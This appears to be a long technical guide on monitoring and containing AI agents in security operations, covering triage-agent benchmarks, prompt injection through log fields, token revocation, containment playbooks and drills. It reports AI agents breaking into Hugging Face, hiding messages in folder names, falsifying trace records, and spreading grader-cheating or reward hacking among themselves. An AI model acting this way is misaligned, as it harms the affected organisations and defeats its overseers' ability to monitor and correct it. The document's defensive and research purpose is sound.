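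Suppliers already use such agents on a large scale. *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Triage Agent handles about 80% of alerts in Defender. That figure doesn't show how many of those alerts the agent handles correctly.

### Results from working SOCs

The strongest claim from live operations comes from the telecoms company Orange. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system by Willem Berroubache, who works on security monitoring there, for monitoring the core of a 5G network. A fast statistical model first discards routine records. Language-model agents then classify the unusual ones, write new detection rules and propose responses. A reviewer agent checks each proposal against a policy written as code, and the proposal is then approved, rejected or sent to an analyst.

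The article reports that average detection and response times each fell by about 40%. The agents also wrote more than 80 detection rules, and the human work on each rule fell from three hours to about 15 minutes. These figures come from an internal benchmark against the operator's previous system. Because the new system changed the filtering, rules and responses at once, nobody can tell how much of the 40% reduction came from AI triage. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system as still in development in June 2026, with a rollout underway.

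Even a real 40% cut may not be enough. It would shorten the 28.5-minute response in the earlier example to about 17 minutes, during which a busy agent could still make more than 500 calls.

Banstola and colleagues worked inside the university's SOC for 14 months and let other analysts use their agent for the last four. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. The researchers calculated this saving by comparing measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, and only volunteers used the agent. Reuse does not prove that the output was correct. The study makes a good case that analysts adopted the agent because they could easily check its evidence. The agent attached a screenshot of each lookup and laid out its findings as an analyst would.

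### How fast an agent can reason

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, report a much faster system, which took 506 milliseconds to go from an alert to a recommended response. The language model used 480 of them, and collecting the context took 18. In the test case, an attacker had stolen a finance worker's password and was moving towards a database server. The model proposed three explanations, other software checked which were possible on the network, and a formula ranked the responses:

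*score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact*

Isolating the worker's machine scored 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and continuing to watch 0.105.

The test shows that one pass through the steps can take half a second, but Roy and Singh did not measure how often the system reaches the right answer. They used a sample of 5,000 login events and an invented network of 50 machines, and the responses were dry runs. The software also ruled out the harmless explanation because it found no service or scheduled task linked to the user. On a real network with an incomplete inventory, software using the same reasoning would treat a missing record as evidence of an attack.

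### Benchmarks of AI investigation

In a larger test, agents often made the opposite mistake and missed real attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of company records through a live SIEM and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from attacks. Using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, they compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

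The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing had happened. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result can also mean that the agent searched for the wrong machine or that a log never arrived. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. One design corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

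Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents. The first plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, the second runs the searches, the third challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and the fourth judges between them. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the investigation was sufficiently complete. This arrangement missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, which works out to about 12 false alarms.

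The test data make that result hard to interpret. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that the simpler designs fail, since they missed attacks that a trivial rule would catch, but weaker evidence that the new design would recognise more varied attacks.

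*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of cases. The researchers, who work for Amazon Web Services, turned 129 real incident patterns into 794 simulated cases on the company's cloud. Their agent recognised 97.1% of attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. They estimate from operational data that experienced analysts recognise 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms, but no analysts worked through the same cases. The agent found only 41.9% of the additional evidence that experts expected a good investigation of an attack to uncover. Responders who relied on its reports alone could contain the wrong accounts.

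When most alerts are false, the amount of review work left depends on the share of false alerts an agent dismisses. The example organisation's first detector raised about 1,000 false alerts a day. An agent that dismissed 73.4% of them would leave 266, which would take about 44 hours a day to review at ten minutes each.

The agent's performance also depends on what it can look up. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which four language models received only an alert and a summary of the network logs. They flagged none of the real attacks, although the full logs contained the evidence.

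### Analysts who trust a "safe" verdict

People are supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, but its verdict can influence their judgement. Antipov's article on AI investigators reported in October 2026 that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had given the verdict "safe". This finding almost certainly comes from a Microsoft trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), because the design and numbers match.

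Bono had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved. The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced mistakes by labelling some malicious emails "non-malicious" and giving a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for the group without AI, a ratio of 2.7 (rounded up to three in the article).

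The effect is large, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison is based on about a hundred decisions. The two groups also received the emails in different orders. Analysts with AI always saw the wrongly cleared email after the ones marked malicious, so some of their extra misses may have come from fatigue or from expecting the remaining emails to be harmless. When the agent wrongly marked a harmless email as malicious, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes, so analysts did not follow the agent blindly in that case.

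Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. Under that policy, analysts working with an agent that made no mistakes found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. They found about five times as many when the agent caught 80% of malicious emails and 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious. Microsoft sells the agent, but the reasoning is sound where a missed email does limited damage and the agent rarely clears a malicious one.

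Bono's policy is a poor one for alerts about agents with broad access. Even the misled analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the AI had cleared, and under this policy they would have caught none. An organisation could let the AI close low-severity alerts and still have people examine every closure that involves customer data, payments or administrator accounts.

The way the SOC presents the verdict can also reduce over-reliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its advice. Explanations of the AI's output sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when the output was easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

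For serious alerts, a SOC could show analysts the evidence first and reveal the AI's verdict after they have recorded their own. Doing this for every alert would lose most of the time the AI saves. Analysts could also judge a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict. Reviewing 50 a day at ten minutes each would take about eight hours.

### Attackers can write to the triage agent

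An attacker may also mislead the triage agent. When a login fails, the log records the username the attacker typed, and a web server's log records the address the attacker requested. An attacker can therefore put instructions in these fields without breaking into any system, and a triage agent that reads the log may follow them.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added several kinds of misleading text to invented attack logs and asked GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, to classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. Without defences, the text misled the model 26.6% of the time on average. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked when the model classified events. Text written as a note from someone in authority led the undefended model to label 68% of attacks harmless.

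Summaries were the most vulnerable, and text that imitated the log's own structure succeeded in 96% of them. The model usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright, so an analyst who read only the summary would be unlikely to see a false statement.

Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. Labelling each field and telling the model that its contents were untrusted reduced the attacks' average success rate to 17.3%. A filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%. Labelling fields and limiting the model to a few fixed answers reduced it the most, to 11.8%, but this combination did worse than labels alone against false claims of authority. The model had no tools and the logs were artificial, so the percentages may be very different for a current agent in a real SOC.

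Seymour ran a more realistic test in *Poisoning the SOC*, tracking which fields carry such text through a production SIEM to the agents behind it. He lists suppressed alerts, decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool calls among the possible effects.

The danger is greater when a triage agent investigates other agents. An ordinary log field holds short text, but an agent's trace can contain whole web pages and documents. If planted instructions hijacked the agent under investigation, they are in the trace that the triage agent has to read. A misbehaving agent can also write a false explanation into its trace, and METR found falsified records in some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion.

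No defence tested so far removes the problem, so a SOC should limit what a misled triage agent can do:

- **Calculate severity without the language model.** The scoring rule above uses alert types and registry entries, so text in a log cannot talk it out of paging someone. The triage agent may raise the score but never lower it.
- **Require evidence for closing an alert.** Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any harmless verdict. Other software can then check that the fields exist and did not come from the attacker.
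- **Give the agent read-only tools.** Banstola and colleagues did this, so a bad run at the university wasted an investigation but changed nothing.
- **Keep permission to act outside the prompt.** In the telecoms system, a separate policy decides whether a response may run. However, the agent that proposes the response also estimates its confidence and how much traffic it could affect, so a misled agent could supply false numbers. Other software should calculate the effect on traffic.
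- **Show the analyst the original record.** A summary can leave out an attack that is obvious in the log.

### Australia's advice on agents in cyber defence

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on 24 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The directorate encourages organisations to keep adopting agentic AI, which it considers a potentially "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

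The directorate advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to extend an agent's autonomy and permissions only as they gain confidence in it. It repeats the six agencies' joint guidance on human control. It also recommends testing agents against deliberate attacks, checking outside tools before using them, and keeping established security measures alongside the new ones. The advice includes no thresholds or test results, so each SOC has to decide how much confidence is enough.

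For the example organisation's triage agent, the stages could look like this:

1. The agent gathers evidence and drafts reports, and an analyst decides every alert.
2. It merges duplicates and closes alerts that match an approved change.
3. It closes other low-severity alerts when it can cite evidence that they are harmless, and analysts judge a sample without seeing its verdicts.
4. It proposes containment, which a separate policy or a person has to approve.

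Before the third stage, the organisation needs to know how many attacks the agent would miss. It would find out much sooner by sending the agent known attacks, including some with misleading text in the logs, than by reviewing closed alerts. If one closed alert in 1,000 were a real attack, a daily sample of 50 would contain one about every 20 days.

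## Containing an agent automatically

A high severity score pages an analyst but does not stop the agent. To stop the agent, the SOC has to remove some or all of its ability to act. A stronger response prevents more harm if the alert is real, but interrupts more work if the alert is false.

### The range of responses

An inline check refuses individual calls, whereas the seven responses below restrict the agent itself. They are listed from mildest to most severe. The speeds are planning estimates for agents whose calls pass through a tool gateway.

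| Response | Speed | What it leaves running | How to reverse it | Harm if the alert was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | From the next call | Everything, at a lower rate | Lift the cap | Work finishes late |
| Remove a tool | From the next call | All other tools | Restore the tool | Tasks that need the tool fail |
| Require approval | From the next call | Calls that need no approval | Drop the requirement | Work waits for a person |
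| Pause the session | Seconds, though a call in progress may finish | Other sessions, and programs the agent has started | Resume from the saved context | One task stops, and a deadline may pass |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to more than an hour | The agent's process, and access tokens that are still valid | Issue new credentials | Every session under that identity fails |
| Isolate the machine | Seconds to a minute | Cloud jobs and copies on other machines | Reconnect it | Everything else on the machine loses its network |
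| Stop the fleet | Minutes, or longer across several platforms | Accounts and programs the agents left elsewhere | Restart the agents in groups | Every service that depends on them stops |

Removing one tool may achieve little because, as Errico and colleagues point out, agents try other routes when an operation is blocked. In the earlier example, support-agent-0417 switched to file sharing when it could not send an email. The SOC would do better to remove every tool that can send data outside the organisation and leave the agent able to read tickets.

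Some platforms also let administrators revoke credentials selectively. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announces that administrators can now revoke one type of a user's credentials instead of all of them at once. If an employee's coding agent uses a personal access token and the employee uses an SSH key, the SOC can cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

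### Why an agent is harder to stop than a user

When a SOC disables an employee's account, the employee usually stops working and phones the help desk. An agent's work can continue in several ways:

- **Tokens already issued** may work until they expire.
- **Sub-agents** may have their own processes and credentials.
- **Scheduled jobs** can start a new session an hour after the SOC stops the old one.
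- **Saved memory** can pass a planted instruction to the next session.
- **Copies elsewhere** may run on another machine or a supplier's platform.

OpenAI dealt with several of these after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more copy, which was handling little traffic.

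The agents had also left a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Stopping the agent that installed it would not have stopped the script, and another agent could have kept sending it commands. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines as well as replace credentials.

An agent may also act under a user's identity, so disabling the agent's own account can leave some of its access in place. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes separate policies for agents that log in as themselves, agents with user accounts, and people who sign in to agents. An organisation that wants to stop all agent activity has to apply all three.

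During an incident, disabling an identity is also better than deleting it. In Microsoft's system, an administrator can create many agents from one template, called a blueprint. Disabling the blueprint disables every agent identity made from it, according to Semperis, an identity security company. If an administrator deletes the blueprint instead, Microsoft may take hours or days to start removing the agents' identities. Once it has removed them, an administrator has 30 days to restore them and must restore each one separately.

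### Access tokens that outlast revocation

An agent often holds an access token, which it presents with each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token blocks renewal, but many services accept an existing access token until it expires because they don't check with the identity provider whether it is still valid.

Suppose the SOC revokes support-agent-0417's refresh token just after the agent has received an access token valid for 60 minutes. At 30 calls a minute, the agent can still make:

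*60 minutes × 30 calls a minute = 1,800 calls*

That is more than twice the 855 calls the agent made during the 28.5-minute response in the earlier example. The SOC's dashboard may show the agent as contained throughout.

ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) tests a partial solution in Microsoft's identity service. With continuous access evaluation, the identity provider tells participating services about events such as a disabled account, and those services stop accepting the token before it expires. The table converts delays into numbers of calls, assuming 30 calls a minute.

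| Case | Time the token still works | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams, most of ERNW's tests | 10–40 seconds | 5–20 |
| Exchange, in ERNW's slower tests | Up to 5 minutes | 150 |
| Longest delay that Microsoft says customers might see | 15 minutes | 450 |
| Ordinary access token | 60–90 minutes | 1,800–2,700 |
| Longest-lived token, if no event revokes it | 28 hours | 50,400 |

ERNW, a security firm, ran only three measurements for each combination of service and event. More worryingly, only 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources it could check supported early revocation, and Microsoft's services for storing files and secrets showed no sign of it. Microsoft issues the 28-hour tokens because it expects certain events to end them sooner. Removing an account from a role is not on Microsoft's list of those events, so a SOC that only narrows an agent's role may not trigger early revocation,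 though ERNW did not test this.

Coverage is even narrower for software identities. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main API, and developers must opt in. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that, where the feature works, an administrator can mark an application as compromised and its access ends without the usual wait. A separate policy must then stop the application from signing in again.

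In ERNW's tests, rules based on network location took effect immediately every time, and a setting for how often users must sign in limited the 28-hour tokens to 60 to 90 minutes. However, according to a Microsoft post, neither control is supported for agent identities.

The organisation can close much of the gap itself by having the tool gateway check a list of blocked agents before every call. A block then takes effect at the next call, whatever the token's expiry time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central check of this kind on each request. Sensitive databases also have to refuse connections that bypass the gateway, or someone who stole a copy of the token could use it to connect to them directly.

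Tokens that last five minutes would limit the leftover calls to 150. ERNW reports that Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes as a general solution but gave up because they made services less reliable. An organisation could still use them for its few most sensitive tools. It should also search for unusually long-lived tokens. On 9 July OpenAI's agents obtained anonymous tokens for the Artifactory package server that were valid for a year.

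### A playbook for suspected data theft

The example organisation's SOAR platform could run the following playbook. The time limits are targets until a drill has tested them.

Automatic containment starts when an agent has read customer data, secrets or private code in a session and then sends or tries to send data to a destination it has not used in the last 30 days.

Steps 1 to 4 are easy to reverse, so they start when the incident's severity score reaches 70. Steps 5 to 7 start at 90, or immediately if the agent has used a decoy credential or somebody has used the agent's credentials from an unfamiliar address.

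| Step | Action | Time limit | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block the agent's outgoing transfers at the gateway and firewall | 5 seconds | Go straight to step 2 |
| 2 | Pause the session and its sub-agents | 10 seconds | End their processes |
| 3 | Page the on-call analyst and notify the agent's owner | 15 seconds | Page a second analyst if nobody answers within five minutes |
| 4 | Save the evidence listed below | 60 seconds | Continue, and record what is missing |
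| 5 | Disable the identity, revoke its refresh tokens and block its access tokens at the gateway and database | 2 minutes | Page the identity administrator |
| 6 | Suspend the agent's scheduled jobs and other sessions | 3 minutes | Block the job scheduler's access to the agent's tools |
| 7 | Find other agents that read the same material, and block their outgoing transfers | 5 minutes | Block the destination for all agents |
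| 8 | The analyst decides whether to resume the agent, keep it stopped or isolate its machine | 15 minutes | Keep the agent stopped and page the SOC manager |

The time limits for steps 1 to 4 start when the score reaches 70, and those for steps 5 to 7 start when each step's own condition is met. The analyst's 15 minutes start when the analyst is paged. A person must approve isolating the machine because 20 agents share it.

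**Evidence saved.** The playbook copies:

- the agent's context, long-term memory and pending calls
- the ticket or document it read before the first suspicious call
- running processes and open connections
- the identifiers and expiry times of its tokens
- the last 24 hours of its gateway, identity and database logs

Pausing a process before ending it gives responders time to copy the agent's context, which may exist only in the computer's memory. The copies must go somewhere agents cannot read, because the context may contain secrets like the signing key that OpenAI's agents found and reused on 19 July.

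**Conditions for restart.** The agent's owner and an analyst must both confirm that:

1. they have found the cause and removed it
2. every old token has expired or no longer works
3. the agent has new credentials and a clean session
4. somebody has checked its memory and scheduled jobs
5. its logs are reaching the SIEM

For the first 24 hours, the agent runs at five calls a minute and cannot send data outside the organisation. If the investigators never find the cause, the agent may restart only with its outgoing tools removed.

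In the incident described earlier, support-agent-0417's score reached 70 at 10:17:05, when its credential logged in to the data warehouse from an unfamiliar address. The playbook would have blocked transfers by 10:17:10 and paused the agent by 10:17:15. Pausing the agent would not have stopped a thief from using its credential elsewhere, so step 5 would also have started at once. Waiting for a score of 100 would have delayed all of these steps until 10:21:40.

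If nobody answers the page, the agent stays paused. OpenAI is building a similar default for its own evaluations, which would end automatically if paged staff did not respond quickly.

### When one alert should restrict other agents

The SOC should restrict other agents if the problem could spread to them through something they share. Suppose 200 of the example organisation's agents work in customer support, and 12 of them have read the ticket used to hijack support-agent-0417. The SOC can remove the ticket, pause those 12 and block the attacker's address for all 200. The other 188 can continue working.

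A credential shared between agents justifies containing more than one of them. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every agent identity made from it. If a SOC finds that an attacker has added one, it should disable the whole blueprint, even if only one agent has triggered an alert.

Agents that share messages or memory may need the fastest response. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader, and the method spread through their shared library. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. A SOC that took 28.5 minutes to respond would have acted after the last one. Making the library read-only as soon as the first false solution appeared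 would have blocked the main route by which the method spread while letting the agents keep working, although they later also shared it in direct messages.

### How far misbehaviour spreads by example

Agents may also copy each other's behaviour without any attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and was told not to write code just to pass the test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that worked in teams and saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

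Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

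Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A SOC that blocks a harmful action should also remove the action from any record that other agents read. Vaid did not test whether removal prevents copying.

These results show that other agents' example can strongly affect an agent, but 44% is not an estimate of how many agents would join a data theft. Every agent faced a test it could not pass honestly, which gave it a reason to cheat. A support agent that sees another agent export customer records normally has no such reason to do the same. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks that worked on a second problem cheated. If the 44% and 2% combine both problems, part of the gap may reflect which problem the agents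 had. All the network runs used one OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The closest security incident is the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents stuck on very hard or impossible tasks shared methods on a message board. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted misbehaving agents as well as influencing them. Vaid's results are a good reason to watch agents that share both a task and a record with the one that misbehaved, but they only weakly support stopping agents that share neither.

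### Automatic or human-approved containment

Automatic containment makes sense when the expected harm from waiting exceeds the expected cost of a false stop. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, the SOC should act without waiting when:

*p × harm during the wait > (1 − p) × cost of a false stop*

Suppose an agent is copying 30 customer records a minute and each stolen record costs the organisation $5. Waiting 25 minutes for an analyst to triage the alert and respond would cost $3,750. If the agent is stopped automatically because of a false alert, it stays stopped for the same 25 minutes, until the analyst releases it. The table shows how likely it must be that the alert is real for automatic action to be worthwhile.

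| Automatic response | Harm prevented if real | Cost if false | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one support agent | $3,750 | $50 | 1.3% |
| Block outgoing transfers for all 200 support agents | $3,750 | $500 | 12% |
| Stop all 200 support agents | $3,750 | $10,000 | 73% |
| Stop the agent that restarts the online shop's failed servers | $3,750 | $20,000 | 84% |

The organisation's first detector raised 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. If every true alert were a separate theft, pausing an agent for each alert would prevent about $35,600 of harm a day, but the false stops would cost $50,000. The second stage of checking left 8.6 true and 20 false alerts a day. Pausing agents automatically for those would prevent about $32,000 of harm a day and cost $1,000.

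About 30% of those remaining alerts are real, which is enough to justify the first two responses in the table but not the last two. The SOC can therefore block transfers automatically and ask a person before stopping every support agent. If the attacker has hijacked ten agents, however, the harm during the wait is $37,500 and the break-even chance for stopping all 200 falls to 21%, so the SOC can stop them automatically too.

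A longer wait at night does not by itself favour either choice. If nobody looks at the alert for three hours, a real theft continues for three hours, and so does a false stop. The harm from each grows by the same factor, so the break-even chance stays the same. This does not hold when most of the harm occurs in the first few minutes, because a thief who has already copied the whole database gains nothing from the rest of the wait.

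The figures don't measure how repeated false stops affect the people who run agents. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents under ordinary application accounts, where the SOC has more trouble recognising them.

Suppliers already sell automatic containment. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that acts by itself on "high-confidence" threats to accounts. A buyer should ask how often such alerts are false, because a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for pausing one support agent could do serious damage if it meant pausing the agent that keeps the shop online.

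### Agents that run critical services

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain. They also recommend designing systems to keep some functions working when others fail. For a critical service, this design has to come first, because stopping the agent can do more harm than the attack.

The example organisation could prepare a simple script that restarts failed servers by fixed rules and takes over when the SOC stops the agent. If this cuts the cost of a false stop from $20,000 to $2,000, the break-even chance falls from 84% to 35%. The SOC can then act on much weaker evidence without improving its detectors.

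A second agent is a poor substitute if it uses the same model and reads the same messages, since the instruction that hijacked the first could hijack it too. If no script is available to replace the agent, the SOC can limit the agent to the restart tool, capped at ten restarts an hour. A hijacked agent could still cause some disruption, but it could not copy customer data. The agent's registry entry should also name the fallback and the person who can take over.

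### Attackers who trigger containment

An attacker may be able to cause an outage by triggering automatic containment, without stealing any data. Suppose the example organisation stops all 200 support agents when five of them try to send data to the same unfamiliar address within ten minutes. An attacker could shut down customer support by filing five support tickets with hidden instructions to send data to such an address. Every alert would be correct, because the five agents would have tried to send the data.

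The organisation can make this harder by restricting the input before it restricts the agents. The playbook could remove the five tickets, hold new ones from the same senders and restart the affected agents in clean sessions. It also helps to limit automatic stops, for example to 20 support agents an hour unless a person approves more.

However, an attacker could use up that limit with decoy tickets and then begin a real theft through a twenty-first agent. The limit should therefore apply only to stopping agents. Once the SOC reaches it, the playbook should block outgoing transfers for all 200 agents and page a person. In the example, this still stops the theft and costs $500 instead of $10,000.

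The controls that stop the whole fleet need their own protection, because an attacker who could use them could stop every agent without needing any tickets. Microsoft describes a temporary hold on all agent logins in an organisation, and advises first running the policies that impose it in report-only mode to see what they would block. An organisation should run this test before an incident, when it has time to study the results. It should also require two people to turn on the hold, and keep their accounts separate from any agent.

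### Restarting safely

Resuming a paused session also restores whatever led the agent to misbehave. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with no cheats on record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. A clean session therefore removed most of the difference, at least for this kind of cheating.

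An agent's notes are more dangerous after a hijacking, because they may contain the attacker's instructions. Dehghantanha lists tokens, long-term memory, working files, search indexes and links between agents among the places an attack can persist. The SOC should restore these from copies made before the first suspicious event, which may be days earlier than the alert. The six agencies likewise recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the organisation can return to one that behaved well.

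Even a clean environment may not be enough if the model has changed. The day after OpenAI restarted its evaluations with a rebuilt package server, agents set up a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI notes that it had trained the agents' model while their earlier board and route to the internet were still available. OpenAI does not show that this training caused the behaviour, but because it might have, any organisation that trains models on its agents' past work should remove sessions from an incident before the next round of training.

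Since the July attack, OpenAI has reviewed each workload separately before clearing it to restart, instead of clearing evaluations as a group. The example organisation could restart five of its 200 support agents first, then 50 and then the rest, with a day between groups. If the problem returned in the first group, the SOC would have to stop only five agents.

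## Testing the monitoring and assigning responsibility

The time limits in a containment playbook are guesses until the organisation has measured them. There are too few real incidents to measure them well, and unnoticed incidents are not recorded, so most of the evidence has to come from tests the organisation runs on itself.

### What to measure

The table gives six measures, with invented results for the example organisation. Its alert figures are based on the two-stage detector described earlier, which leaves analysts about 20 false alerts a day.

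| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recorded | Agents whose events reach the SIEM ÷ agents known to exist | 2,000 ÷ 2,100 = 95% |
| Tool calls recorded | Calls in the SIEM ÷ calls in independent records, such as database logs | 999,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.9% |
| Detection rate | Planted test events that raised an alert in time ÷ planted test events that ran | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% |
| False alerts per analyst per day | False alerts that reached analysts in a day ÷ analysts who worked that day | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 |
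| Time to contain | Time when the agent could do no further harm − time of the first harmful action | Median 2 minutes, 95th percentile 47 minutes |
| Alerts closed without review | Alerts that software closed with no person looking ÷ all alerts | 981 ÷ 1,010 = 97% |

All six can look good while the monitoring is poor.

**Agents recorded.** The 2,100 known agents include the 100 unlisted ones that the organisation's search found, but not any that it missed. The organisation can estimate how many it missed if it searched in two ways. Suppose identity records revealed 80 of the 100 unlisted agents, network records revealed 60, and 40 appeared in both. If the two searches are independent, the total number of unlisted agents is about:

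*80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120*

About 20 agents are therefore still missing. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same agents, such as those that run on a vendor's computers.

If the monitoring records 99.9% of a million daily tool calls, it still misses 1,000. That matters little if the missed calls are scattered among 2,000 agents, but they could also be every call made by two agents, leaving those two unmonitored. The organisation should report the lowest recording rate for any single agent alongside the average.

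A measured detection rate may be too high if the people who wrote the detection rules also choose the tests, because they know which attacks the rules catch and may test mostly those. The rate is also wrong if it includes tests in which the agent ignored the planted instruction, because the monitoring had nothing to detect. If a team plants 30 instructions, the agent follows 20 and the SOC detects all 20, the detection rate is 20 out of 20. Reporting 30 out of 30 would exaggerate the evidence, and reporting 20 out of 30 would count the 10 ignored instructions as missed detections.

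**False alerts per analyst.** A SOC can lower this number by raising its alert thresholds, but it then misses more attacks. The average also understates the workload on weekends, when fewer analysts work. An analyst who covers a Sunday alone receives all 20 false alerts, which take 200 minutes at ten minutes each.

**Time to contain.** Suppose 15 weekday drills took two minutes each and five weekend drills took 47 minutes each. The median would be two minutes, and only the 95th percentile, 47 minutes, would show the weekend delay. Both figures exclude incidents that nobody detected, and both depend on when timing starts. If OpenAI had started timing at its first internal record of the Medicare breach, it would have left out up to 54 days.

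**The share of alerts closed without review** can be high and still acceptable if the software closes the right alerts. As with the triage agent, planting attacks tests this sooner than sampling closed alerts, because even if the example organisation's second stage broke and closed all 9.5 real alerts a day, they would make up less than 1% of the alerts it closed. A low share can also be misleading, since an alert counts as reviewed even if an analyst opens it and closes it three seconds later.

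### A drill from start to finish

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. The example organisation could test them on a copy of a support agent, giving the copy the usual tools and monitoring but a database of invented customers. A file on the copy's machine would contain a decoy credential, such as a cloud key that grants no access.

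1. **Prepare.** The agent's owner and the SOC manager approve the drill. A controller from outside the on-call team chooses the time, tells nobody on call, and can end the drill at any moment. The test agent gets no exemption from any detection rule.
2. **Plant the instruction.** The controller files a support ticket about a late delivery. It adds that the agent must use the key in the file to check the account before replying. Only the test agent can read this ticket queue, so no real agent can follow the instruction.
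3. **Start the clock.** Timing begins when the agent uses the decoy key, which is the first action that would have been harmful.
4. **Time each stage.** The controller also holds a copy of the agent's access token and tries a harmless read with it every ten seconds. Containment is complete only when the agent has stopped and the database refuses the token, whatever the dashboard shows.
5. **Clean up.** The controller tells the on-call staff, removes the ticket, replaces the key and labels the records as a drill, so that they do not distort the agents' baselines.
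6. **Fix and repeat.** The team corrects whatever failed and runs the same drill again.

The organisation runs the drill on a Tuesday morning and again on a Saturday night. The invented results are times since the first use of the key, in minutes and seconds.

| Stage | Tuesday, 10:00 | Saturday, 03:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Record reaches the SIEM | 0:12 | 0:14 |
| SIEM raises a critical alert | 0:13 | 0:15 |
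| Playbook pauses the session | 0:22 | 0:25 |
| An analyst acknowledges the page | 1:30 | 11:40 |
| Database refuses the old token | 1:50 | 47:00 |
| Analyst decides what to do next | 9:30 | 52:00 |

The software paused the agent within 25 seconds both times, so a drill that ended there would have been recorded as a success. On Saturday, however, the first analyst did not answer, and the script that blocks tokens failed because its credential had expired the day before. The playbook then paged the identity administrator, but none was on call. At 30 calls a minute, a thief with a copy of the token could have made 1,410 calls in those 47 minutes.

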